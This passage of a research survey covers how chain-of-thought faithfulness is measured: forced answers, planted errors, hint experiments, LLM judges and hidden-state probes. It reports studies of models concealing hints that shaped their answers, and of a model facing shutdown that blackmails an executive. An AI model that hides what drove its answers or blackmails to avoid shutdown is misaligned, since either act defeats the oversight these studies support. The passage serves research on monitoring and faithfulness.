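Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure commitment without making the model generate an answer. For a yes-or-no question, they take the text up to each token and compute how probable the model finds each verdict as the next thing to write. The measure is the difference between the two log probabilities:

$$\delta_t=\log P(\text{yes}\mid\text{text up to }t)-\log P(\text{no}\mid\text{text up to }t)$$

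A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets about 88% of the probability shared between the two verdicts. The commitment time is the first token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and never changes sign afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues explain that letting the model finish from each point in a trace would not show whether it had already committed to an answer. Their model decodes greedily, always picking the most probable token, so from any point it would reproduce the rest of the original trace and reach the same answer.

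In their main task, Qwen3-4B fills in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. Responses were about 37 to 54 tokens long, and the lead averaged 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of this task and 31 in a task comparing two sums. In a rerun with stricter formatting, the averages were only 3.5 to 4.7 tokens for the three versions and 13.7 for the comparison task. The lead was positive every time because its definition includes only tokens before the verdict.

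The template weakens the result further. It requires the model to write the total, then "even" or "odd", and then the verdict. In the main version, half of the leads were ten tokens or fewer, roughly the length of the parity line and the word "Verdict". So in about half of the traces, the preference seems to have settled only after the model had written the total, and the rest of the template followed from that total.

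The method also resembles forced answering. Halfway through the template, the model is about to write another sum, so δ compares two verdicts that it wasn't going to give at that point. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on the wording of the verdicts, but they also found a good reason to distrust confident early answers. In the main version, δ changed sign about four times per trace. A rule that stopped once a strong preference had held for three tokens predicted the eventual answer in 52% of traces, about as well as a coin toss. In the stricter rerun, a rule tuned on other traces was right about 90% of the time or better. Without such tuning, strong confidence in a forced answer isn't enough to show that the model has committed to it, and commitment may become visible only once the trace is complete.

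### Planting an error and letting the model continue

If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, it didn't need the rest of the text. A wrong step might still have changed the answer, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests. The researchers take a question that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly in at least three steps. They alter one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or stating that a wrong option is clearly right. They then delete everything after that step and make the model continue. Because the model continues the same text instead of answering in a new turn, it has less opportunity to start again from the question.

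A model can respond in three ways to an error inserted into its written reasoning. In silent bypass, it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it points out the error and fixes it. In error propagation, it ends with a wrong answer. The LLM judge's instructions affect whether it classifies a response as silent bypass or self-correction, so the propagation rate is more reliable.

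| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (harder reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without interference was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three datasets, so errors propagated more often where the model was weaker. But the kind of error also differed, because the researchers had altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and inserted false statements on the other datasets. To separate the two factors, they swapped the kinds of error. False statements on GSM8K propagated in only 6.5% of cases. Altered numbers propagated in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multistep arithmetic problems, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

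A regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. This split overstates the role of difficulty. Within multistep arithmetic, propagation was 18.6% for false statements and 64.5% for altered numbers, so the type of error mattered a great deal. The regression gives this subtask its own difficulty level, above the rest of BBH, and therefore attributes much of its high propagation rate to difficulty, even though its rate for false statements was well below the BBH average.

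The comparison within MMLU is more convincing because every subject has the same format and received the same five kinds of false statement. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. But the researchers measure difficulty by how often the model is right. In a subject where it is usually wrong, more of its correct answers are lucky, and any disturbance might make them wrong. However, continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted words than those that bypassed the error, which suggests that luck is not the whole explanation.

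The results for the DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model of the three, don't rise steadily with difficulty. The researchers attribute this to its training, which encourages self-checking. However, they altered steps in the explanation the model writes after its thinking block. If the block stayed in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it. These figures therefore don't show how much a reasoning model depends on its thinking.

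Researchers also disagree about which outcome is desirable. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gives a model a high robustness score when it stays correct despite corrupted reasoning, while a test of dependence would treat the same result as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the text. Saffarini, in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, asked eleven Claude and GPT models for two answers to each problem, one following the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. The faithfulness rate was 56.1% overall, 67–69% for the newest models and 35–42% for the smallest. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. The difference may arise because Saffarini asked the models to follow the corrupted reasoning, which tests whether they can, and stronger models probably can more often.

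### Correct steps and a wrong answer

The continuation test starts only from correct answers, and the filters in the commitment study favour them, so both tend to miss traces in which the reasoning is right but the answer is wrong. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) looked for this failure with the Novel Operator Test. They define logical operators by truth tables, give some of them invented names such as BLIF and ZENT, and ask a model to evaluate chains like (A ZENT B) ZENT C. A program can check each step because it is a table lookup.

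On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, every written step was correct and the last one came to True, but the model answered False. It never made the reverse mistake. In chains that mixed different operators, 17 of its 19 errors also followed correct steps. When Rao and colleagues showed the 31 traces to the same model in new conversations and asked for the value of the last step, it gave the right value every time.

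The written reasoning in these traces did not determine the answer, since a reader would expect True and the model said False. Rao and colleagues still call the reasoning faithful because its steps are correct. The medical case about tonsillar tissue had the same mismatch between reasoning and answer, though there a user had challenged the model first.

The cause is unclear. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on False as uncertainty grows over a long chain, but its accuracy recovered on chains of eight to ten operations. Their prompt may have contributed, because it told the model to answer with only True or False and the model wrote out its steps anyway. When a different prompt required the model to look up each step explicitly, errors fell from 34 to none in 300 problems. That prompt changed the form of the whole response, so the improvement doesn't identify what caused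 the errors.

They also describe the failure as structural. The overall rate stayed about the same as sampling randomness varied, but rerunning the 31 problems with randomness at zero reproduced the mismatch in only 46% of them. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors on chains of this length.

### Text the model did not write

All these tests put a model in a situation that doesn't arise when it runs normally. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls the phrase that forces an answer a "soft intervention", because the model might otherwise have reconsidered. Corruption also makes the model continue from words it may never have generated.

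Models often react to changes in their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited traces from nine open reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. The models usually recovered, even when the edit inserted an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph of Wikipedia. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in unedited reasoning. The share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one case, a model wrote "Wait" after a correct step written by another model, then accepted the step.

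A planted error may therefore prompt a model to check its work when its own errors would not. If so, the continuation test would overstate how well a model catches its own mistakes and understate how much its answer depends on its written reasoning. A model that recovers from an error may also still fail to find it when asked. When Saffarini asked whether a corrupted trace contained an error, the models flagged it in 1.5% of cases, or 4.1% with a hint.

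Edits can also change an answer without changing what the text claims. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning up to a given point, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7% and stayed low as the model continued. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any planted error did. It also made the reasoning about 60% shorter in three of the models, but much longer in two others. In these cases the answer depended on the text, but partly on its style.

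Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, try to avoid foreign text by resampling. They let the model continue many times from the same point and keep the runs in which its next sentence has the meaning they want. They tested this in a scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern, or sentences taken from other traces, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

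Resampling gives a clean comparison because runs that start from the same prefix differ only in the tokens sampled afterwards. Identifying which part of the new sentence matters is harder, because a resampled sentence that expresses doubt may also name a specific alternative plan, while a handwritten one is likely to be more generic. Near the insertion, the model's plan shifted in 67% of cases with resampled sentences, only slightly more than the 62–65% with the others.

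After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Removing statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. A test that deleted each sentence only once could miss this difference.

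They also took 40 traces in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it, and gave the opening sentences of each to the same model without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The hint's influence must therefore have come through the sentences themselves, as in the second planet trace.

In Macar and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence, whereas *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found one large jump in most traces. The two studies used different models and questions, but they also measured different things. Macar and colleagues let the model finish reasoning from each point, so they measured which answer the reasoning so far was leading to. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* forced an answer, which measures what the model would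 say if it had to stop there. Reasoning can make an answer steadily more likely for many sentences before the model would give it when forced to stop, and forcing answers would show only the point where the model's answer changed.

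## LLM judges that label the written reasoning

Cutting or corrupting a trace takes many extra runs, and the model has to continue from text it didn't write. An LLM judge avoids both problems because it only reads the trace and labels it according to the researchers' instructions. This is cheap enough to do on a large scale. Young paid $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to label 10,276 traces. But the label describes a text, and its implications for the model depend on what the researchers asked.

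### What a judge receives and returns

Researchers use judges for three jobs. A judge that checks whether a trace acknowledges a hint receives the trace, the type of hint and the answer the hint pointed to, and returns yes or no. A judge that checks whether a step follows from the ones before it receives those steps and the new one, and returns 1 or 0. A judge that checks whether the text has reached an answer receives the trace up to some point, and returns that answer or reports that there isn't one yet.

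Judges can disagree even about whether the text has reached an answer, as the planet question shows. Suppose a judge reads the second trace up to the false figure for Saturn's day. The text has given Jupiter ten hours and Saturn a little over nine, but it hasn't named an answer. A judge that sticks to what the text states will report no answer, while one that compares the two figures will report D. A judge that uses outside facts about astronomy could report C before the text has compared any planets. Unless the instructions specify whether an implied answer counts, the point where the answer is marked as reached will depend partly on how much the judge infers.

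A judge's labels can also depend on whether it is given the correct answer. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces for behaviours such as self-correction and confidence calibration (whether the certainty a model expresses fits the strength of its reasoning). Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o labelled their confidence well calibrated, and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer along with each trace. A judge is unlikely to call confidence justified when it can see that the model's answer is wrong, so this label may mostly record whether the answer was right. In a manual check of 120 traces, people agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of labels for six behaviours, but if they also knew the correct answers, their labels could have the same bias.

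### The hint experiment

Leaving a hint out of the written reasoning is unfaithful only if the hint influenced the answer, so the hint experiment is designed to test for that influence. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted option, they count the hint as influential and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

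Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at Anthropic for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did. Both models are now well out of date, but later studies still usually compare their results with these two figures.

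Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong option. One hint attributed the option to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A third placed an answer key in the question's metadata, a fourth described what an automated grader expected, and a fifth offered an answer from a key that someone had accessed without permission. The sixth added no text and only moved the wrong option to position A. The five written hints produced 10,276 influenced traces.

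Comparing two runs can't show that the hint caused a particular switch, because the model might have changed its answer anyway. The reordering condition, which adds no text, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The models switched to the target option in 186 of its 5,976 runs. If as many switches happened by chance when the hint was an earlier conversation, they would account for 29% of the 650 traces counted as influenced by that hint, and those traces could be faithful without acknowledging it.

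With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the two judges applied different criteria.

### One set of traces, three rates

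Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* isolates the effect of the criteria by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The simplest searches for 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as faithful, which gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. The second, which Young calls the pipeline, runs the same search, then has three LLM judges vote on the traces without a match. Its rate was 82.6%. The third uses Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge of every trace, and its rate was 69.7%.

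The pipeline's judges see only the traces that matched no keyword, and they can only add faithful labels, so the pipeline's rate can't be lower than the keyword search's. Young asked both these judges and Sonnet whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer. The gap between 82.6% and 69.7% is therefore mostly due to the difference between a keyword search and a judge, and is weak evidence of how much LLM judges differ from one another.

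The keyword figures are also inconsistent. Young's rates for the 12 models do average 74.4%, but the rates for the five hints average about 82%. If the rates for the hints are right, the three judges changed fewer than 1% of the labels.

Some models ranked differently depending on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The classifier a study uses could therefore change which model someone chooses for its transparency.

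The disagreement was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Source of the hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer key in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

Young's *Lie to Me* concludes from Sonnet's labels that models are least open about hints that exert social pressure, such as the professor's opinion. The pipeline's labels would have supported nearly the opposite conclusion, since the professor's opinion has the highest rate in the pipeline's column.

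### Agreement beyond chance

The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of traces on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels independently at its own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

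For the professor's opinion, the pipeline and Sonnet both called 1,095 traces faithful and both called 54 unfaithful. The pipeline alone called 883 faithful, and Sonnet alone called 2 faithful. They agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 traces, so $p_o$ is 0.565. The pipeline's faithful rate was 0.972 and Sonnet's was 0.539, which gives

$$p_e=0.972\times0.539+0.028\times0.461\approx0.537$$

$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx0.06$$

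The two classifiers are more closely related than this suggests. Given how many traces each one called faithful, they could have agreed on at most 1,153, and kappa would still have been only 0.064. Sonnet also rejected 54 of the 56 traces that the pipeline rejected. The two seem to place traces on much the same scale, with Sonnet applying a far stricter threshold for calling one faithful.

The metadata hint has a higher kappa, but its disagreements are harder to explain that way. The pipeline accepted 151 traces that Sonnet didn't, and Sonnet accepted 297 that the pipeline didn't. In one of Young's examples, a model writes that D best fits the "expected format". The phrase doesn't match any keyword, but Sonnet classifies it as an indirect reference to the answer key, though it could just as easily be filler.

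### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Most of the disagreement comes from traces in which the model mentions the hint and then claims not to have used it. One example is the trace in which a professor suggested B and the chemistry also supported B. In another of Young's examples, the model notes that it previously answered C, says it will reconsider the problem from scratch, calculates an equilibrium constant and chooses C. Again, the keyword search accepts the trace and Sonnet rejects it.

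Young considers both labels defensible. Sonnet's label seems better for explaining the answer. The model gave a different answer without the hint, which casts doubt on the written claim that it worked the problem out from scratch. The keyword label is good enough for a monitor that only needs to detect that a hint was present.

By Young's account, however, Sonnet bases its verdict on taking the calculation at face value and concluding that the hint didn't matter. That conclusion is probably wrong, and it leads to a sensible label only because the experiment has already selected traces in which the answer switched. Outside an experiment, nobody would know about the switch, and the same judge reading the same trace would report that the answer rests on a calculation, as the trace implies.

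A judge's label also depends on which part of the output it reads. Many reasoning models write their thinking in a separate block before the answer they give the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both parts of 10,506 traces from the same experiment for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of traces, in both parts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in the thinking in 93.0% of traces and in none of the answers.

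Some words on Young's lists are too common to show acknowledgement, such as "consistent" for the earlier conversation and "source" for the metadata. Thinking is usually much longer than the answer, so these words are more likely to appear there by chance. The lists for the professor and the unauthorised key are more specific, and the key's list still gives a thinking-only share of 62.7%. The pattern is therefore probably real, even if the measured size of the gap is inaccurate. A judge that reads only the answer will therefore miss many acknowledgements.

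### Planting errors for judges to find

With hint traces, no one knows for certain which label is right. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) avoid this problem by creating flaws themselves. They start from 450 math solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step. A language model then rewrites one middle step in each solution so that it no longer follows, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". They give three judges two tests. In the first, the judge sees the solution up to the altered step and is asked whether that step follows. In the second, the judge sees the whole solution and is asked to find the first step that doesn't follow. They repeat both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

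| Judge | Broken step flagged | Sound step flagged | Broken step located in full solution | Sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 found the most broken steps partly because it also flagged so many sound ones. In the full solutions, every judge reported an error in at least 88% of altered cases but identified the broken step much less often. When judges picked the wrong step, it tended to be too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first suspicious step.

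A modest error rate per step is enough to produce the many false alarms on full solutions. The median solution had 13 steps, and a judge that wrongly flags one sound step in ten, independently each time, would wrongly flag about 75% of sound solutions of that length. The judges did better than this, but a reasoning model's trace can run to hundreds of steps, and a judge looking for any unsupported step would probably flag at least one in almost every trace that long.

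Mittal and Arike also test whether judges notice missing steps. They remove between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, and the judge scores from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning remains. With 70% removed, the average scores were still between 2.91 and 3.29, compared with a reference average of 2.17.

GPT-4.1 assigned the reference scores using the full solution and a list of the missing steps, which makes the 2.17 a questionable standard. The list could lower a score even when the remaining text is easy to follow, and a capable judge may fill in routine algebra without noticing a gap. The scores do support the weaker conclusion that judges are poor at telling which solutions are missing more. Their rankings had a correlation of at most 0.33 with the reference, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were nearly unrelated to it when only 10% of the steps were missing.

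Both tests in C²-Faith measure whether a judge can check an argument, although the paper describes them as measures of faithfulness. Checking an argument is close to checking the soundness condition that Barez and colleagues set, and reasoning can fail that condition and still be faithful.

### Comparing judges with human readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human labellers. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. They looked for reasoning that seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, and for reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common problem was a skipped step.

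Like a judge, these experts saw the question, the written reasoning and the answer. They had no access to hidden states and ran no interventions, so their labels record how the text looks to a careful reader. Their kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, but Shen and colleagues calculated it after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. It therefore doesn't show how often two people would agree independently.

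Some of the labels are debatable. In one published example, a model's reasoning trace addresses whether "coma" originally stood for a phrase. It states that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes that it never stood for anything. The experts marked the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the etymology and overturns nothing earlier in the trace.

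Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods against these labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful traces a detector finds with the share of the traces it flags that are unfaithful. A judge that read the whole trace did best in most comparisons. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 77.7, while the five methods that altered the reasoning or the options scored at most 52.6. The comparison favours the judge because its prompt contained essentially the same definitions that the experts had used. Its score may therefore reflect that it applied the experts' criteria, which is useful if those criteria identify unfaithful reasoning correctly.

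The judge's F1 scores were usually lower on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from the two smaller models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning. But F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer. On the algebra questions, random guessing scored about 40 on the smaller models' traces and 10 to 14 on the other two models', so at least part of the drop is unrelated to how convincing the text was.

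AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfaithful traces are. It is the chance that a random unfaithful trace gets a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used AUROC to rescore detectors on 1,303 traces from a later release of the benchmark. The paper's judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question and the model's full response but not the correct answer, and returned a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

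The judge's AUROC was 0.782, so it ranked about 78 of every 100 such pairs correctly. But a rule that labeled every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.703, because 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer. Much of the judge's score could therefore come from detecting mistakes rather than unfaithfulness.

To rule this out, Angdembay and colleagues scored correct and wrong answers separately. The judge reached 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. They also tested automatic metrics based on how the answer's probability changes when steps are removed, how much that probability varies over the course of the trace, and whether earlier text supports each step. At best, these scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on correct answers. On wrong answers, none did detectably better than chance, although the sample was small enough that a modest effect could have been missed.

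The judge's score dropped less from correct to wrong answers in algebra (0.905 to 0.880) than in logic (0.799 to 0.624). A reader can check whether one line of algebra supports the next even when the result is wrong, but with a logic puzzle or an obscure fact, an honest mistake and an invented justification may look much the same.

The experts may also have had trouble telling faithful from unfaithful traces when the answer was wrong. If the human labels are less reliable on wrong answers, every detector will score worse there. The labels have also changed between releases. The original paper counted 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers, while the later release has 107, although it contains more traces overall. In the earlier version, only 52% of unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer.

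The conflict between human labels and the step-removal metric is even harder to interpret. The metric counts reasoning as more faithful if removing steps changes the answer's probability more. Against the human labels, it had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance, and 0.333 on correct answers. The answers in traces that people called faithful generally depended less on the text. Angdembay and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model that can really solve a problem will recover the answer when a step is missing.

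They conclude that researchers should check the metric against human labels before treating it as ground truth. It seems at least as reasonable to doubt the labels. Removing steps is a crude test of whether the answer depends on them, but the experts could only judge how the text read. A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write a clear solution, and a reader will call that solution faithful even though the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

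To check the result without human labels, Angdembay and colleagues collected traces in which a model first answered wrongly and then, given a hint, switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal metric again ranked these as more faithful than ordinary correct solutions, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the researchers acknowledge that the ordinary solutions all came from problems the models had solved unaided, where removing a step should matter less. Llama also solved 59% of the hinted problems when given them again without a hint, so many of its switches may have had little to do with the hint.

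## Comparing hidden states with the text, step by step

An LLM judge can identify where a trace names an answer, but not whether the model had already settled on it. Researchers check this by probing the hidden states at the same point in the trace and comparing the result with the judge's. How much unfaithful reasoning they find depends heavily on what they count as a match.

### Three predictions from the same prefix

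Boppana and colleagues predict a model's final answer from each prefix of its reasoning in three ways. They run an attention probe on the hidden states, they force the model to answer, and they ask a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to infer from the text so far which option the model will choose. They define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the monitor and the other two methods at a given point. A large gap means the answer can already be extracted from the model but not yet inferred from its text.

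In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answers a question about what the term "New World Order" means. The probe assigns option B more than 90% confidence before the model writes anything. The model then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence does not change.

DeepSeek-R1's performativity rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where many questions only need recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where most need several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer did well from the start, while the monitor lagged. On GPQA-Diamond, all three improved gradually together. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models reason genuinely through hard problems but do little genuine reasoning on easy ones. They add that "performative" describes a mismatch and doesn't imply deception.

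The monitor is slow to predict because it is instructed not to solve the question, to treat any discussion of the options as neutral, and to return "N/A" rather than guess too early. If "N/A" counts as a wrong prediction, the monitor's accuracy starts near zero, while a probe with no information would be right 25% of the time. A monitor that predicted earlier would narrow the gap. But the monitor had the same instructions on both benchmarks, so they can't easily explain why the results differ between the benchmarks.

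Poor probe transfer could explain some of the smaller gap on GPQA-Diamond, because a probe that works less well there will show a smaller gap. For GPT-OSS-120B, the other large model in the study, the probe averaged only 50.7% on GPQA-Diamond, and the forced answer was right more often when the two disagreed. Some information about the answer was also available early on these hard questions. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

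The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning early. Once the probe's confidence in any option reached 95%, they took that option as the answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

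A lower threshold saves more. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek-R1 used half as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy.

These savings are compatible with a performativity rate of almost zero on GPQA-Diamond. If a third of the text can be cut without any loss, some of it was unnecessary, but performativity measures whether the text has disclosed the answer. By the time the probe was confident, the monitor could presumably identify the answer too. A trace with the answer in its first sentence and ten more pages of text would have a performativity of about zero.

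Smaller models appeared less performative. In the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the gap between probe and monitor on MMLU-Redux was smaller for smaller models, mainly in the first half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models find the same questions harder, so they have more genuine reasoning to do in writing. That is plausible, but the best probe's average accuracy also fell, from 88% in the full model to 73% at 32 billion parameters and 55% at 1.5 billion. This drop could occur because smaller models settle on an answer later or because their probes learned less.

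### Backtracking and changes of mind

A model might write "wait" as if it were reconsidering when its answer is already fixed. To look for this, the researchers had the monitor mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then selected the traces where the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces qualified. These traces had 0.020 backtracks, reconsiderations or realisations per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

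Changes of course were therefore about half as common when the probe was confident throughout. In the abstract of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Boppana and colleagues write that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The comparison by confidence doesn't support that strong a claim. It suggests that most changes of course reflect real uncertainty, but that a fair number occur in traces where the probe stayed confident.

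The researchers found no consistent link between individual moments of reconsideration and shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the size of the window and the shift. A written "wait" may still accompany a change in the hidden states, but this method can't match one to the other.

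### The same word for another measure

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, train models to stop writing once they have committed to an answer, and they also report a "performativity ratio". They force an answer after every step and take the first correct one as the point of commitment. Every later step counts as performative. If a trace has T steps and commitment comes after step c, its ratio is

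$$\frac{T-c}{T-1}$$

They train a probe on these labels and use it to compute the ratios they publish. On MMLU-Redux, the ratio is the share of traces that the probe scores above 0.9. For their baseline, a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, it was 0.016, or 8 traces out of 500. This can't be compared with DeepSeek-R1's 0.417 on the same benchmark, which comes from a difference in accuracy between two kinds of reader, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the small model is less performative.

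The forced-answer definition also has a weakness, because the model may later change its first correct answer. A model guessing at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and forcing an answer after every step gives it many chances to guess correctly. A model that settles early on a wrong answer gets a ratio of zero.

### Agreement, gap and five kinds of mismatch

Where Boppana and colleagues compare accuracy across many traces, Li and colleagues score each trace by itself. Their framework, Detect-Classify-Compare, makes two yes-or-no checks at every step: whether the logit lens puts the correct answer above 0.3, and whether the text has stated it yet. Belief-CoT Agreement, or BCA, is the share of steps where the two results match. The Convergence Timing Gap, or CTG, is the number of steps from the lens's first yes to the text's first yes:

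$$\mathrm{BCA}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[b_t=c_t],\qquad \mathrm{CTG}=t_{\text{text}}-t_{\text{lens}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the results for the lens and the text at step $t$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. An invented trace of eight steps shows how the scores work:

| Step | Probability of the correct answer | Change | Above 0.3 | In the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | | no | no | match |
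| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | no | no | match |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | no | mismatch |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.01 | yes | no | mismatch |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.00 | yes | no | mismatch |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.00 | yes | no | mismatch |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.00 | yes | yes | match |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.09 | yes | yes | match |

Four of the eight steps match, so agreement is 0.5. The lens finds the answer at step 3 and the text states it at step 7, so the gap is 4 steps. A lens that never found the answer would have higher agreement, 0.75, because it would match the text on the first six steps.

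Li and colleagues then sort the mismatches into five types. They give exact cutoffs for premature convergence and confabulated steps. The other three rows below are based on their published examples.

| Type | What triggers it | In the invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| Premature convergence | The lens finds the answer at least two steps before the text states it | Once, for the whole trace |
| Confabulated step | A mismatch where the probability changes by less than 0.02 | Steps 4, 5 and 6 |
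| Hidden reasoning | A large jump in probability with no new answer in the text | Step 3 |
| Contradictory states | A mismatch where the lens is confident | Steps 3 to 6 |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches that ends without an acknowledged revision | Probably the run from step 3 to step 6 |

The trace is simple: an answer shows up in the lens early and in the text later. Yet it seems to trigger all five types, including a "correction" when nothing was wrong and a "contradiction" when the text had not yet reached its conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and they describe them as a way to break down mismatches, without claiming that each has its own cause. In 12,004 traces, premature convergence never occurred without another type, and its severity correlated at 0.94 with that of contradictory states.

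### How often lens and text agreed

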